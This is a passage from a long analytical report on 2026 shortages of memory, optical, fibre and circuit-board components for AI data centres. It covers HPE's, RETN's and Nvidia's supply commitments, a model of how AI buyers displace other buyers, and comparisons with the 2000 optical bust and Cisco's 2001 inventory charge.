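| Q1 2027 | +5 to 10% | 0 to −5% |
| Q2 2027 | +3 to 8% | Falling |
| Q3 2027 | 0 to +5% | Falling |
| Q4 2027 | 0 to +5% | Falling |

If these forecasts are right, DRAM will cost 8 to 31 percent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, while flash will already be in oversupply. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects smaller DRAM price increases in early 2027 and stability from about mid-year.

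The forecasts also give a rough estimate of DRAM output growth. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to rise 69 percent in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. At the midpoints in the table, the average price in 2027 would be about 33 percent above the 2026 average if prices were flat between the first two quarters of 2026, and 50 percent above it if they doubled. The rest of the revenue growth must come from volume, so output would grow by 13 to 27 percent. This assumes that HBM prices change at the same rate as other DRAM prices, which they may not.

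New factories won't ease the memory shortage quickly. In late 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and Samsung had scheduled its next large factory in Pyeongtaek for 2028. A factory then needs many months to reach full output.

Industry sources cited in Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, expect DRAM supply from leading manufacturers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. This seems to contradict the estimate of growing output, but the sources probably mean the supply available to buyers without long-term contracts. Total output can't be falling that much, because prices would then have to more than double to meet TrendForce's revenue forecast. Han also writes that manufacturers are restricting shipments, so a buyer may go without memory that already exists.

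### Chips from contract foundries

Broadcom and Nvidia design switch chips but rely on foundries, which are factories that make chips for other companies, to manufacture them. The foundry they rely on most is TSMC in Taiwan. The newest switch chips use the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing process as the newest accelerators, so they compete for the same machines.

Switch chips need only a small part of this capacity. The three-tier network described earlier needs one switch chip for every 13 accelerators, and the eight-plane design needs one for every 21. If a switch chip took as much silicon as an accelerator, a foundry could make enough switch chips for the whole network by moving 5 to 8 percent of its accelerator capacity to them. Most accelerators now contain more silicon than a switch chip, so the real figure is probably lower.

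A serious foundry shortage for switches is therefore more likely to come from poor planning than from a lack of machines. An advanced chip spends three or four months in the factory, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. A switch maker that waits a year for chips spends most of that time queued behind customers who reserved capacity earlier. Foundries and their largest customers have good reason to fix such a shortage, because accelerators are worth much less without switches.

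A switch also contains dozens of small chips that regulate power or control fans, and these simpler chips can be harder to get. Foundries make them on older equipment and earn little on each one, so they have less incentive to add capacity, and no single buyer is important enough to make them do so.

### Circuit boards, glass cloth and capacitors

The circuit board of a fast switch often has more than 30 layers of copper wiring. The manufacturer separates the layers with laminate, a sheet of woven glass cloth soaked in resin, and presses them together under heat. It then drills thousands of holes and plates them with copper to connect the layers. Boards with more layers take more factory time, and they fail more often because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole board.

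The fastest signals need better glass cloth than ordinary circuit boards use. The material around a copper wire absorbs part of the signal, and the loss grows with the data rate, so board makers use special glass with lower losses. They also use a flatter weave, because switches send each signal over a pair of wires, and if one wire runs above a glass bundle while the other runs above resin, the two halves arrive at slightly different times. Board makers also need glass that barely expands when heated, because the solder joints under a large chip can crack if the material beneath them expands more than the chip.

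Few companies make these grades of glass, and Nittobo of Japan dominates the supply of the low-expansion type. Accelerator packages and server boards need similar cloth. Adding capacity requires furnaces for the special glass as well as looms, and customers have to test each new material before they use it. A switch maker can't substitute standard cloth, because the board might then lose too much signal to run at full speed.

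Capacitors are much easier to manage. They store a little charge next to a chip and release it when the chip suddenly needs more current, which happens constantly in AI clusters because their traffic comes in bursts. If a switch uses 5,000 capacitors at one cent each, they cost $50, or about 0.1 percent of the price of a $40,000 switch, so a large manufacturer can afford to store a year's supply. Capacitor shortages should therefore delay small manufacturers more than companies such as Arista, which could afford a large reserve of much more expensive parts.

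### What HPE and Cisco told investors in 2026

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American maker of servers and network equipment, was already struggling with the cost and supply of memory in March 2026. Memory made up more than half the cost of a server's parts, according to MarketBeat's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. HPE signed multiyear supply agreements and encouraged customers to buy servers with less memory. It also added contract clauses that let it change the price after a customer had ordered.

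HPE also gave some customers priority. Chief executive Antonio Neri said the company "prioritizes higher-margin product orders", according to CRN's *HPE CEO Antonio Neri*. A customer that wants cheap, standard servers would wait longer than one that buys expensive models, even if both ordered on the same day.

Orders kept growing faster than deliveries. In September, HPE reported the largest quarterly orders and the largest backlog in its history, according to StatementDog's *惠普企業 (HPE) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. For the quarter that ended on October 31, *HPE Stock Falls 7% After Hours Despite 50% Revenue Growth* (Ehsan, 2026) reports $4.5 billion of orders for AI systems and $2.5 billion of revenue from them. Barring cancellations, the backlog of AI systems must have grown by about $2 billion in three months. At that quarter's rate of delivery, HPE would need nearly two and a half months to clear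 the addition alone. Parts shortages explain only some of this gap, because customers don't want all the systems immediately. HPE plans to begin shipping systems for Oracle, and systems based on AMD's Helios design, later in its fiscal year.

HPE's revenue is also a poor measure of how many machines it shipped. Its server revenue rose 94.7 percent from a year earlier, to $8.8 billion, but much of this may reflect higher prices. If its average server cost 50 percent more than a year before, it shipped only about 30 percent more servers. Networking revenue, which depends less on memory, grew 12.3 percent.

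HPE has pushed back its forecast for the end of the shortage. In March, its executives expected high memory prices to last well into 2027. In November, Neri expected memory, flash and other critical parts to remain scarce until at least the second half of 2028, according to Ehsan. *HPE's stock slides despite record revenue growth and upbeat forecast* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he expected the shortage to last through the end of that year. Both versions conflict with TrendForce's forecast of a flash surplus in 2027. Neri has a reason to predict a long shortage, since it supports the price increases that HPE is passing on to customers. But HPE would suffer if it signed expensive multiyear contracts just before prices fell.

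Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment for businesses, told investors in 2026 that it had secured its supply of chips and was working to use less memory in its products. Using less memory takes engineering work, but unlike outbidding another company, it leaves more memory for everyone else.

### The network operator that waits 18 months

RETN operates a long-distance fiber network in Europe and Asia. In a white paper published on November 9, 2026, it said the AI boom had raised the price it paid for optical network equipment by about 50 percent since the start of the year and had delayed its orders. Orders that once took about three months now took 12 to 15, and some took 18 or more, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026).

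These waits are plausible. Ciena, a leading maker of long-distance optical equipment, entered 2026 with a backlog of about $5 billion, roughly equal to a year of its sales at the time. Its finance chief called the company "essentially sold out" for the coming quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena’s optical orders soar*. A customer at the back of that queue would wait about a year, or longer if Ciena served its largest customers first.

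The 50 percent price increase probably doesn't apply to the whole market. The research firm Dell'Oro found that sales of optical transport equipment, which carries data between cities and data centers, rose 24 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. If every buyer had paid 50 percent more for that quarter's deliveries, the volume would have fallen by 17 percent, which is unlikely given how much more hyperscalers were buying. RETN's figure more likely describes new orders, while much of the equipment that arrived in the summer was sold at prices agreed a year earlier. Large buyers may also have negotiated smaller increases.

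More expensive memory could explain about half of the increase. Memory prices had climbed to four or five times their level of about a year earlier, according to CBINEWS's *AI建设潮推高光网络设备价格，交付周期最长拖到18个月* (2026). Desmond (2026), in *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope*, quotes a forecast that memory will reach up to 25 percent of the cost of network hardware. If memory reached that share after its price rose to 4.5 times its earlier level and nothing else changed, it started at about 7 percent, and total costs rose by about 24 percent. Other parts and higher profit margins would have to account for the rest of the increase.

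RETN blames AI along with shortages of raw materials and skilled workers, limits on energy, geopolitical tension and transport problems, according to IT之家's *AI热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半* (2026). It also concedes that many operators had postponed upgrades to save money, so they now have to buy at the worst possible time. RETN sells network connections and benefits if customers reserve them early, but this admission makes its account more credible.

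Fiber has also become scarce. RETN estimates that the average spot price of fiber in 2026 could be 2.8 to more than five times the 2025 level, and it expects shortages until at least 2028. In May, some cables took a year to arrive and two large Chinese manufacturers were running at full capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers require 36 times more fiber*. Customers used to accept two separate routes to a distant location, but many now want four or more to make their connections safer, which adds to the shortage.

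### Businesses, small memory buyers and smaller clouds

Ordinary businesses have seen an even sharper change than RETN. Matt Kimball, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Desmond that companies that used to get deliveries within 30 to 45 days now wait 6, 12 or even 18 months. He had heard this from companies with 1,000 servers as well as those with 10,000. Gartner, a research firm, reported that memory prices had risen by 50 to 200 percent, PC prices by 35 to 45 percent and some server prices by more than 125 percent.

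The smallest buyers of memory are losing access to it more directly. Many of them buy from module makers, which mount DRAM chips on small circuit boards that plug into a PC or server (these are unrelated to optical modules). Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, reports that the supply imbalance is likely to worsen in 2027 as memory makers sign more long-term agreements. These agreements protect the customers that sign them but leave less memory for other buyers.

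TechNews and Evertiq both report that makers of consumer electronics bought less as prices rose. Liu reports in *Memory hikes slow telecom orders, but network chipmakers stay upbeat* that telecom operators have slowed some orders for the same reason. Data centers usually displace other buyers through price, and suppliers seldom refuse a sale outright. The price rises until a phone maker settles for less memory, and the chips go to a data center instead.

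There is less evidence about smaller cloud companies. They buy from server makers such as HPE and pay whatever price increases those companies pass on, but they usually can't offer the large, long commitments that secure priority. They may also find it harder to borrow. According to Ehsan, HPE's management said its financing arm had not lent to new cloud companies or other risky customers. This caution is sensible, but it means a young cloud company has to find cash for servers whose prices have risen sharply.

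### How far AI buyers can grow by displacing others

AI buyers can displace other buyers only until they take a part's whole output. Suppose they start with a share s of that output, and output grows by a fraction g in a year. If output starts at 1, AI buyers begin with s and can take at most 1 + g a year later, so their purchases can grow by a factor of at most (1 + g)/s.

With s = 0.5 and g = 0.25, the limit in the first year is 1.25/0.5 = 2.5. At that limit AI buyers take all the output, so afterward their purchases can grow only as fast as output does, by a factor of 1.25 a year. Extrapolating the first year's growth would therefore greatly overestimate the supply in later years.

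AI buyers will never take all the memory, because hospitals, banks and phone makers will pay a great deal for the memory they need most. Suppose AI buyers start with a share s of output, and output then grows by a fraction g. If other buyers keep a fraction r of their previous purchases, they take r(1 − s) of the original output, and AI buyers' purchases grow by a factor of (1 + g − r(1 − s))/s. When r = 1, other buyers lose nothing and AI buyers take all the growth in output.

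Applying this to memory requires an estimate of s. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that DRAM and flash will make up 47 percent of major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also forecasts that their total capital spending will rise 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027. Since that total was roughly $430 billion in 2025, the companies would spend about $400 billion on memory in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. TrendForce's later revenue forecasts imply that the memory industry will sell about $1.0 trillion of DRAM and flash in 2026 and $1.57 trillion in 2027. The cloud companies' share would therefore be about 40 percent in 2026 and 55 percent in 2027.

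This estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. Cloud companies use some of their memory for purposes other than AI, and AI developers outside this group also buy memory. The forecast for 2027 looks especially high. If total spending rises from 100 to 150 and memory's share from 47 to 68 percent, spending on everything else would fall from 53 to 48, even though that includes buildings, power equipment and most of the cost of accelerators and networks. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts of memory revenue, which suggests its August figures for cloud spending on memory were also too high.

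Still, the forecasts give a rough estimate of the displacement TrendForce expects. By the figures above, other buyers' spending on memory would rise 16 percent, from about $605 billion to $700 billion. If average prices for all memory are 30 percent higher in 2027 than in 2026, those buyers would get about 11 percent less memory, so r would be about 0.9, and total output would grow by about 20 percent.

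Fast optical modules are different because few ordinary businesses use them. No source publishes the share of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules that goes to AI clusters, but 90 percent is a reasonable guess. If prices per module stay the same, Bank of America's forecast that the market will double in 2026 would make g about 1.

| Share of their purchases that other buyers keep (r) | Example: s = 0.5, g = 0.25 | Memory: s = 0.4, g = 0.2 | Fast modules: s = 0.9, g = 1 |
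|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| 90% | 1.60 | 1.65 | 2.12 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.17 |
| None | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.22 |

Taking supply from other buyers adds almost nothing to the number of modules AI buyers can get. They can double their purchases because factories are doubling their output, and if that expansion slowed, taking modules from others could not make up for it. Displacement matters much more for memory. Memory factories would increase output by only 20 percent, but AI buyers could increase their purchases by 65 percent if other buyers gave up just a tenth of theirs.

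That growth slows as the AI share rises. If other buyers keep buying a tenth less memory each year and output keeps growing by 20 percent, AI purchases would grow by 65 percent in the first year, 45 percent in the second and 35 percent in the third. The rate would then fall toward 20 percent.

The formula also wrongly treats HBM as interchangeable with other memory. A wafer taken from phone memory yields only a third as many bits of HBM, so AI buyers gain less than other buyers lose. Counting wafers is more accurate than counting bits when the extra memory goes into accelerators. Long contracts slow displacement further, because a phone maker with a supply agreement can keep its supply until the agreement ends.

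Optical transport equipment lies between memory and fast modules. Jimmy Yu of Dell'Oro expected spending on optical links between data centers to grow by 40 percent in 2026, as it had in 2025 (Tomás, *AI boom reshapes optical networking as hyperscaler spending accelerates*, 2026). He forecast 16 percent growth for the whole optical transport market and thought supply might be the main limit on it (Converge Digest, *Dell’Oro*, 2026).

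These two growth rates limit how much other buyers' spending could have grown. If links between data centers made up 40 percent of the market in 2025, their growth would account for the whole 16 percent, and other spending would stay flat. At a share of 30 percent, other spending would grow by about 6 percent, and at 50 percent it would fall by 8 percent. Even in the most favorable case, a modest rise in prices would leave telecom operators with less equipment than the year before.

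## Nvidia and the cloud companies: paying suppliers in advance

Telecom operators and small memory buyers wait longest partly because larger customers have already reserved the output. At the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised its suppliers $390 billion, about 40 times what Arista had promised its own in June. Meta and other cloud companies have also signed long agreements, and some customers help pay for a supplier's factory.

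Advance payments can increase the supply of parts if they fund factories that would otherwise open later or never. They can also leave other buyers with less if they only reserve output that those buyers would have bought. Which effect is larger depends on the terms of each agreement and on when new factories start production.

### Six ways to secure a scarce part

The table lists the main arrangements, roughly in order of how much the buyer puts at risk before receiving any parts.

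| Arrangement | Who bears the loss if demand falls | What it reveals about the scarcity the buyer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The supplier | Almost nothing, because a high forecast is free |
| Cancellable order | Mostly the supplier, apart from any cancellation fee | Little, because the buyer may have placed the same order elsewhere |
| Non-cancellable order | The buyer, up to the value of the order | The buyer expects parts to be hard to get until the delivery date |
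| Long-term agreement with minimum purchases | The buyer up to the minimum, the supplier above it | The buyer expects scarcity for much of the contract |
| Prepayment or help with factory costs | The buyer, who may also lose the money if the supplier fails | The buyer expects existing factories to be too small |
| Equity stake | The buyer, together with the other shareholders | The buyer expects the supplier to remain valuable |

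Suppose a new production line costs $100 million and earns $50 million a year, after materials and wages, for as long as demand lasts. The line earns $200 million if demand lasts four years, but if demand collapses after one year, the supplier loses half its investment, even if a customer had forecast that demand would last.

A three-year agreement with minimum purchases guarantees the supplier $150 million, so it profits even in the bad case. In that case, the customer pays at least $100 million for two years of parts it doesn't need. If the customer instead pays half the cost of the line at the start, the supplier breaks even in the bad case, and the customer loses at most $50 million. Either arrangement can persuade a cautious supplier to build.

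An equity stake puts money at risk for longest but doesn't entitle the shareholder to any parts, so buyers usually combine it with a purchase agreement. The stake partly protects the buyer against high prices, because a shortage that makes lasers more expensive also tends to make the laser maker more valuable. But share prices move for many other reasons. Lumentum's shares fell by a third in two weeks of October 2026, from about $1,121 to $754 according to 24/7 Wall St., while its lasers were still sold out.

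### Nvidia's stakes in Lumentum and Coherent

In March 2026, Nvidia announced that it would invest $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent. Both agreements also include a purchase commitment of several billion dollars and rights to future production capacity. Neither is exclusive, so both companies can still sell to Nvidia's competitors. The announcements didn't give the prices, the amount of capacity Nvidia can claim or the penalty if a supplier delivers late.

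The $2 billion was a very large sum for Lumentum. Converge Digest reports that it accounted for nearly all of the increase in the company's cash that quarter, when capital spending was $125 million. Capital spending rose to $167 million the next quarter, and even at that rate $2 billion would cover three years.

Lumentum was considering a new factory before Nvidia invested. In February, Hurlston said that the company was asking large customers to share the cost of expansion and would guarantee their supply for years in return, according to StatementDog. Lumentum had $1.16 billion in cash and short-term investments at the time, and its adjusted operating profit was about $168 million a quarter. It could probably have paid for a factory itself, but it would have had less money to spare and would have lost much more if demand fell. It announced the Greensboro plant less than four weeks after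 Nvidia's investment. Nvidia's money therefore most likely led Lumentum to plan a larger factory or to build it sooner, though Lumentum might well have built one anyway.

An investment in a supplier doesn't turn into an equal amount of new equipment. Lumentum also had other uses for its cash, which fell by $434 million in the June quarter, mainly because holders of its convertible debt converted their holdings, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum's quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*.

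The effect on Coherent is harder to judge. Its plan to double its indium phosphide capacity dates from November 2025, so Nvidia's investment can't have caused that expansion, though it may pay for the next one.

Some of the money in this market also goes to suppliers further up the chain. The advance payments to AXT described earlier total about $109 million, and the Greensboro plant would be of little use without wafers.

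### An order of more than $5 billion

In November 2026, Lumentum reported a design win with purchase commitments of more than $5 billion. A design win means that a customer developing a product has chosen a supplier's part for it. This product uses near-packaged or co-packaged optics, and 24/7 Wall St. calls the win Lumentum's second major one of this kind.

The order is worth about a year of Lumentum's total sales at its September rate. Lumentum's executives expect near-packaged products in 2027 or 2028, so the customer has committed well before it can use most of the parts. If Lumentum delivers them evenly over three years, the order will bring in about $1.7 billion a year. According to Converge Digest, Lumentum's management thinks the Greensboro plant could support $5 billion in revenue, about three times that amount.

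The size of the order suggests that the customer expects a long shortage, because a customer that expected plenty of lasers in 2028 would have good reason to wait and bargain for a lower price. But Lumentum may have to develop parts that fit only this customer's product, and a supplier would ask for a firm commitment before doing that even without a shortage.

Semiconductor Today reports that Lumentum's long-term agreements for pump lasers also offset part of its planned capital spending. Lumentum hasn't disclosed how much the customers contribute. The agreements are good evidence that advance payment increases supply, because Lumentum plans to quadruple its shipments. Few suppliers would expand that much based on forecasts alone, particularly when most of their customers need a product for only one purpose.

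Lumentum's management told investors in May that there was little near-term risk of a laser surplus because customers were still seeking long-term agreements. These agreements protect Lumentum's revenue, but they don't prevent a surplus. If customers have promised to buy more lasers than they turn out to need, the extra lasers will sit in their warehouses.

### Meta's fiber agreement with Corning

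In January 2026, Meta agreed to buy up to $6 billion of optical fiber, cable and connectors from Corning, an American glass company, through 2030. Corning said it would expand its factories in North Carolina, including a cable plant in Hickory whose main customer is Meta.

The agreement's maximum of $6 billion over five years averages $1.2 billion a year, roughly a fifth of what Corning's optical communications business sold in 2025. Meta and Corning haven't published the minimum that Meta must buy, so the firm commitment could be nearly the whole amount or very little of it. Corning bears the risk for everything above the minimum. Its decision to expand suggests that the minimum is substantial.

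Meta signed before most of the rise in fiber prices that RETN described. If the contract fixes the price, Meta has avoided much of that increase. A small operator pays the current price and may wait a year for cable. Nvidia has also signed a multi-year agreement with Corning, which it announced alongside its agreements with Lumentum and Coherent.

### Nvidia's supply commitments since 2025

Nvidia's investments in laser makers are a small part of what it has promised its suppliers. The table compares Nvidia's supply commitments with its revenue. It lists agreements to rent cloud computing separately because they don't secure any parts.

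| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Revenue for the quarter | Commitments divided by revenue | Cloud service agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about $31bn | $46.7bn | 0.7 | $12.6bn |
| October 2025 | $50.3bn | $57.0bn | 0.9 | $26.0bn |
| January 2026 | $95.2bn | $68.1bn | 1.4 | $27.0bn |
| April 2026 | $119bn | $81.6bn | 1.5 | — |
| July 2026 | $279bn | $96.2bn | 2.9 | $29bn |
| October 2026 | $390bn | $115.8bn | 3.4 | — |

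The first figure is an estimate from Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on which the company reported a 63 percent increase over the following quarter. The next two come from Boardroom Alpha and Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. The figures for April and July 2026 come from Nvidia's quarterly report to the US securities regulator (Nvidia, 2026). *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the total for October.

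Over these five quarters, commitments grew more than twelvefold while revenue grew 2.5-fold. In the last quarter, commitments rose by $111 billion. Nvidia's cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion. If it received goods worth roughly that much, it must have made about $140 billion of new commitments.

Most of this money is for memory and manufacturing facilities rather than optics, according to Nvidia's July filing. Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, so part of the increase in commitments reflects higher prices.

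Another part reflects commitments that extend further into the future. Of the $279 billion in July, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following year, $88 billion in the year after that, and the remaining $12 billion later. Arista, by contrast, expected nearly all of its parts within 12 months. If none of Nvidia's earlier commitments extended past January 2028, then $100 billion of the $160 billion increase between April and July came from commitments due after that date.

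### How the commitments compare with expected sales

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in January. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, finance chief Colette Kress forecast that revenue would grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, and the company raised this forecast in November. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reports guidance of close to $130 billion for the current quarter. Revenue for fiscal 2027 should therefore be about $424 billion, and growth of 70 percent would bring revenue to $720 billion in fiscal 2028. At the gross margin of 72 to 73 percent that Kress expected, those sales would cost Nvidia about $198 billion.

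By July, Nvidia had committed $87 billion for fiscal 2028, less than half of this cost. It wasn't ordering more than it expected to need that year, and it still had most of its purchases to arrange.

Nvidia had committed $92 billion in orders for the six months to January 2027, but its cost of sales for that period will probably be about $66 billion. Some of the remaining $26 billion will go into inventory, which had already grown by $10 billion in the first half of the fiscal year as Nvidia prepared to launch its Vera Rubin systems. Some may be advance payments for capacity that suppliers will provide later.

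The October total leaves Nvidia more exposed. If its sales levelled off at $130 billion a quarter, $390 billion would cover its costs for almost three years. Nvidia can reduce this exposure somewhat by cancelling, postponing or changing some of the agreements before it places firm orders, usually at a cost. Its filing doesn't give the share that is already firm. The $390 billion therefore mixes several of the arrangements in the table and isn't strictly comparable with Arista's non-cancellable orders. At the end of July, Nvidia had set aside $2.1 billion for orders that exceeded its needs.

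Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales at least until January 2028. According to Kress, customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100 percent in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia thought it could supply only 70 percent growth. That would leave supply 15 percent below demand. Forecasts cost customers nothing, however. The $88 billion that Nvidia had committed for the following year is better evidence that it expects parts to stay scarce, because it would lose money if it were wrong.

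### Promises to customers

News reports often combine Nvidia's supply commitments with very different obligations. One example is Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*, from November 2026. The $530 billion matches the sum of the amounts in the July filing, but only a fifth of it is guarantees.

| Nvidia's obligations, July 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
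| Supply and capacity | $279bn |
| Cloud services for its own research and development | $29bn |
| Cloud agreements that support AI cloud companies | $36bn |
| Data center leases that have not yet begun | $45bn |
| Equity investments | $25bn |
| Capital expenditures | $8bn |
| Guarantees for customers' data centers (maximum, including one signed in August) | $108.5bn |
| Total | $530.5bn |

Only the item in the first row secures parts from suppliers. Most of the larger items below it help customers build data centers for Nvidia's systems. For example, an AI cloud company buys Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia promises to rent some of the resulting capacity. That promise gives lenders some confidence that the data center will have a paying customer. The cloud company can rent that capacity to someone else at a better price, which reduces what Nvidia owes.

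Shilov reports that commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by October. This figure probably excludes the guarantees. Without them, the July total was $422 billion, and the $111 billion rise in supply commitments would account for almost all of the increase since then.

Together, the two sets of promises are risky. Kress expected AI developers that rely on Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. If they ran out of money, Nvidia would lose their orders and might have to pay some of their data center costs, while its suppliers could still demand payment for parts. The annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt reached a record 0.82 percent in July, or $82,000 for $10 million of debt, according to *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record* (Stan, 2026). That is still low, so investors considered a default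 unlikely. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, called the criticism of these deals "ridiculous".

### Does the money create new supply?

Some of Nvidia's spending clearly pays for additional capacity. In October 2026, it announced deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of chip substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The new capacity should become available in 2027 and 2028. Lumentum's customers are also paying for pump laser equipment that didn't exist when they signed.

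These suppliers remember earlier customers who wanted large quantities and then disappeared, so they have reason to prefer a smaller factory. They are also much smaller than Nvidia, which reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the October quarter. Suppliers can afford to build more when the company best able to absorb a loss takes on the risk.

It is harder to show how much the suppliers would have built anyway. Prices and profits were rising, which normally encourages investment even without help from customers, and Lumentum and Coherent already had expansion plans before Nvidia invested. The evidence supports the claim that advance payments led suppliers to build larger factories sooner, but it provides no good estimate of how much larger or how much sooner.

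### Who gets less in the meantime

Tom's Hardware argues that Nvidia's purchasing leaves its rivals without enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. It also reports that Huang had apparently begun to doubt whether the strategy was sustainable. The article says Nvidia's supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in one quarter, but Nvidia's filing shows an increase of $160 billion.

Large commitments alone don't prove that rivals got fewer parts. Suppose a supplier makes 100 parts a year and sells 40 of them to its largest customer. Without an advance payment, output would grow to 110 in 2027 and 120 in 2028. If the customer kept its 40% share, other buyers would get 66 parts in 2027 and 72 in 2028. Suppose instead that the customer pays in advance for a factory that raises 2028 output to 160, and in return reserves 60 parts in 2027 and 80 in 2028. Other buyers would then get only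 50 parts in 2027, because the factory wouldn't be ready, but 80 in 2028. If the customer had reserved 100 parts in 2028, other buyers would get only 60 that year and be worse off in both years.

Lumentum's lasers fit this pattern. Until Greensboro opens, Lumentum can supply Nvidia with more lasers only by improving existing plants or reducing another customer's share. After that, the outcome depends on how much of Greensboro's output Nvidia and the other large customers have reserved. The order of more than $5 billion may have taken some of the capacity still available in August 2026.

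Nvidia's commitments were large but far too small to corner the memory market. TrendForce expects DRAM sales of $1.15 trillion in 2027. Even if everything Nvidia had committed for fiscal 2028 by July was for DRAM, it would amount to less than 8 percent of those sales. If the whole increase up to October was also for DRAM in the same year, the share would be 17 percent. Nvidia's share is certainly much higher for high-bandwidth memory, which competing accelerators need. The companies most likely to lose out are therefore other chip designers, including AI developers such as OpenAI that are designing their own accelerators.

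Small developers that rent computing power are in a different position, because some of the parts Nvidia reserves end up in the clouds they use. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's data center sales to hyperscalers rose 102 percent from a year earlier, while those to smaller clouds and other businesses rose 138 percent, increasing the second group's share of data center revenue from 41 to 45 percent. Nvidia's purchasing doesn't appear to have favored the largest cloud companies over its other customers.

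However, these sales figures don't show who uses the machines. Hyperscalers rent capacity from smaller clouds when their own data centers are full, and the largest AI developers rent from them too. Kress said every cloud's Nvidia systems were fully in use. A small developer can therefore have trouble renting accelerators even when the number in independent clouds has more than doubled.

Nvidia's financial help can also reduce a developer's choice of hardware. In August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a site in Ohio that OpenAI will use. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. OpenAI gets a data center that it might not have been able to finance alone, but competing chip makers can't sell accelerators or switches for most of the site, even if they have plenty of both.

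## The shortages of 2000 and 2021: when orders overstated demand

Nvidia and the cloud companies have backed their orders with money, so those orders are better evidence of demand than a forecast. But buyers of networking equipment also ordered far ahead in 2000 and 2021, and both times new orders fell sharply once parts became available. After the 2000 shortage, makers of optical components lost most of their sales for several years. After the 2021 shortage, Cisco's annual revenue fell about 6 percent, while Arista kept growing.

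### The optical boom and its collapse

Sales of optical components for fiber networks more than doubled every year for four years and reached $6.85 billion in 2000, according to *Component manufacturers must reassess their priorities* (Lively, 2001). New American carriers had borrowed heavily to build national networks before they had enough customers. Internet traffic was doubling annually. According to Laser Focus World's *How the mighty hath fallen* (2003), some forecasters believed it was doubling every three months, which would be 16-fold growth in a year.

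Components ran short, partly because manufacturers had rushed new designs into production while yields were still low. Equipment makers then ordered more than their customers had asked for. In late 1999, one equipment maker told its suppliers to quadruple their capacity within 12 months and hold more stock, or it would replace them. Component makers demanded large purchase agreements in return, and some made customers commit to more parts than they knew they needed, so a large agreement didn't prove that demand was real.

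Equipment makers over-ordered because they feared that a missing $20 part would keep them from shipping a multimillion-dollar system, according to Lightwave's *2003 promises higher component revenues* (2003).

The boom ended when carriers ran short of money and cut their spending. The figures for US carriers in the table come from Lightwave's *Pivotal year for pump lasers*.

| Measure | Before the fall | After the fall | Change |
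|---|---|---|---|
| US carriers' spending on optical products | $14bn in 2000 | $2.2bn in 2002 | −84% |
| Sales of telecom lasers | $5bn in 2000 | $0.67bn in 2002 | −87% |
| Cisco's quarterly revenue | $6.7bn to January 2001 | $4.73bn to April 2001 | −29% |

Excess stock could explain the whole fall in component sales in 2001. Lively's firm, RHK, estimated this stock at $1.8 billion that spring. If buyers had accumulated all of it in 2000, they had used only about $5.05 billion of the components they bought that year. If they used components at the same rate in 2001 and used up the excess first, they would have bought $3.25 billion, or 53 percent less than in 2000. RHK expected a fall of 30 to 35 percent and thought some of the excess would last into 2002.

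Makers of long-distance equipment took most of their components from excess stock for 18 to 24 months, according to Lightwave's *Gradual component growth to accelerate through 2006* (2003). That stock can't explain why component sales stayed low afterward. By 2002, carriers were spending so little that laser makers would have lost most of their sales even if nobody had over-ordered.

Forecasters were slow to see how far the market would fall. In May 2001, RHK still expected a decline of only about 10 percent that year in the market for components used in networks that send many wavelengths down one fiber (Compound Semiconductor, 2001).

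### Cisco's $2.25 billion charge

Cisco, then the dominant maker of internet routers, misjudged demand in a similar way. In *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (Los Angeles Times, 2001), a former manager said some customers ordered the same product two or three times to get it sooner. Customers tired of waiting also ordered from several distributors and canceled the other orders once one distributor had delivered. Until then, Cisco's order backlog included all of them.

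Cisco responded by stockpiling parts with long lead times and signing purchase commitments for more. An early warning appeared in Cisco's quarterly report for January 2001, which showed that provisions for unwanted inventory had reached $338 million in six months, up from $154 million a year earlier. On April 16, Cisco told investors in its *Business and Financial Update* (2001) that quarterly revenue would fall by about 30 percent. It also announced 8,500 job cuts, including temporary and contract workers.

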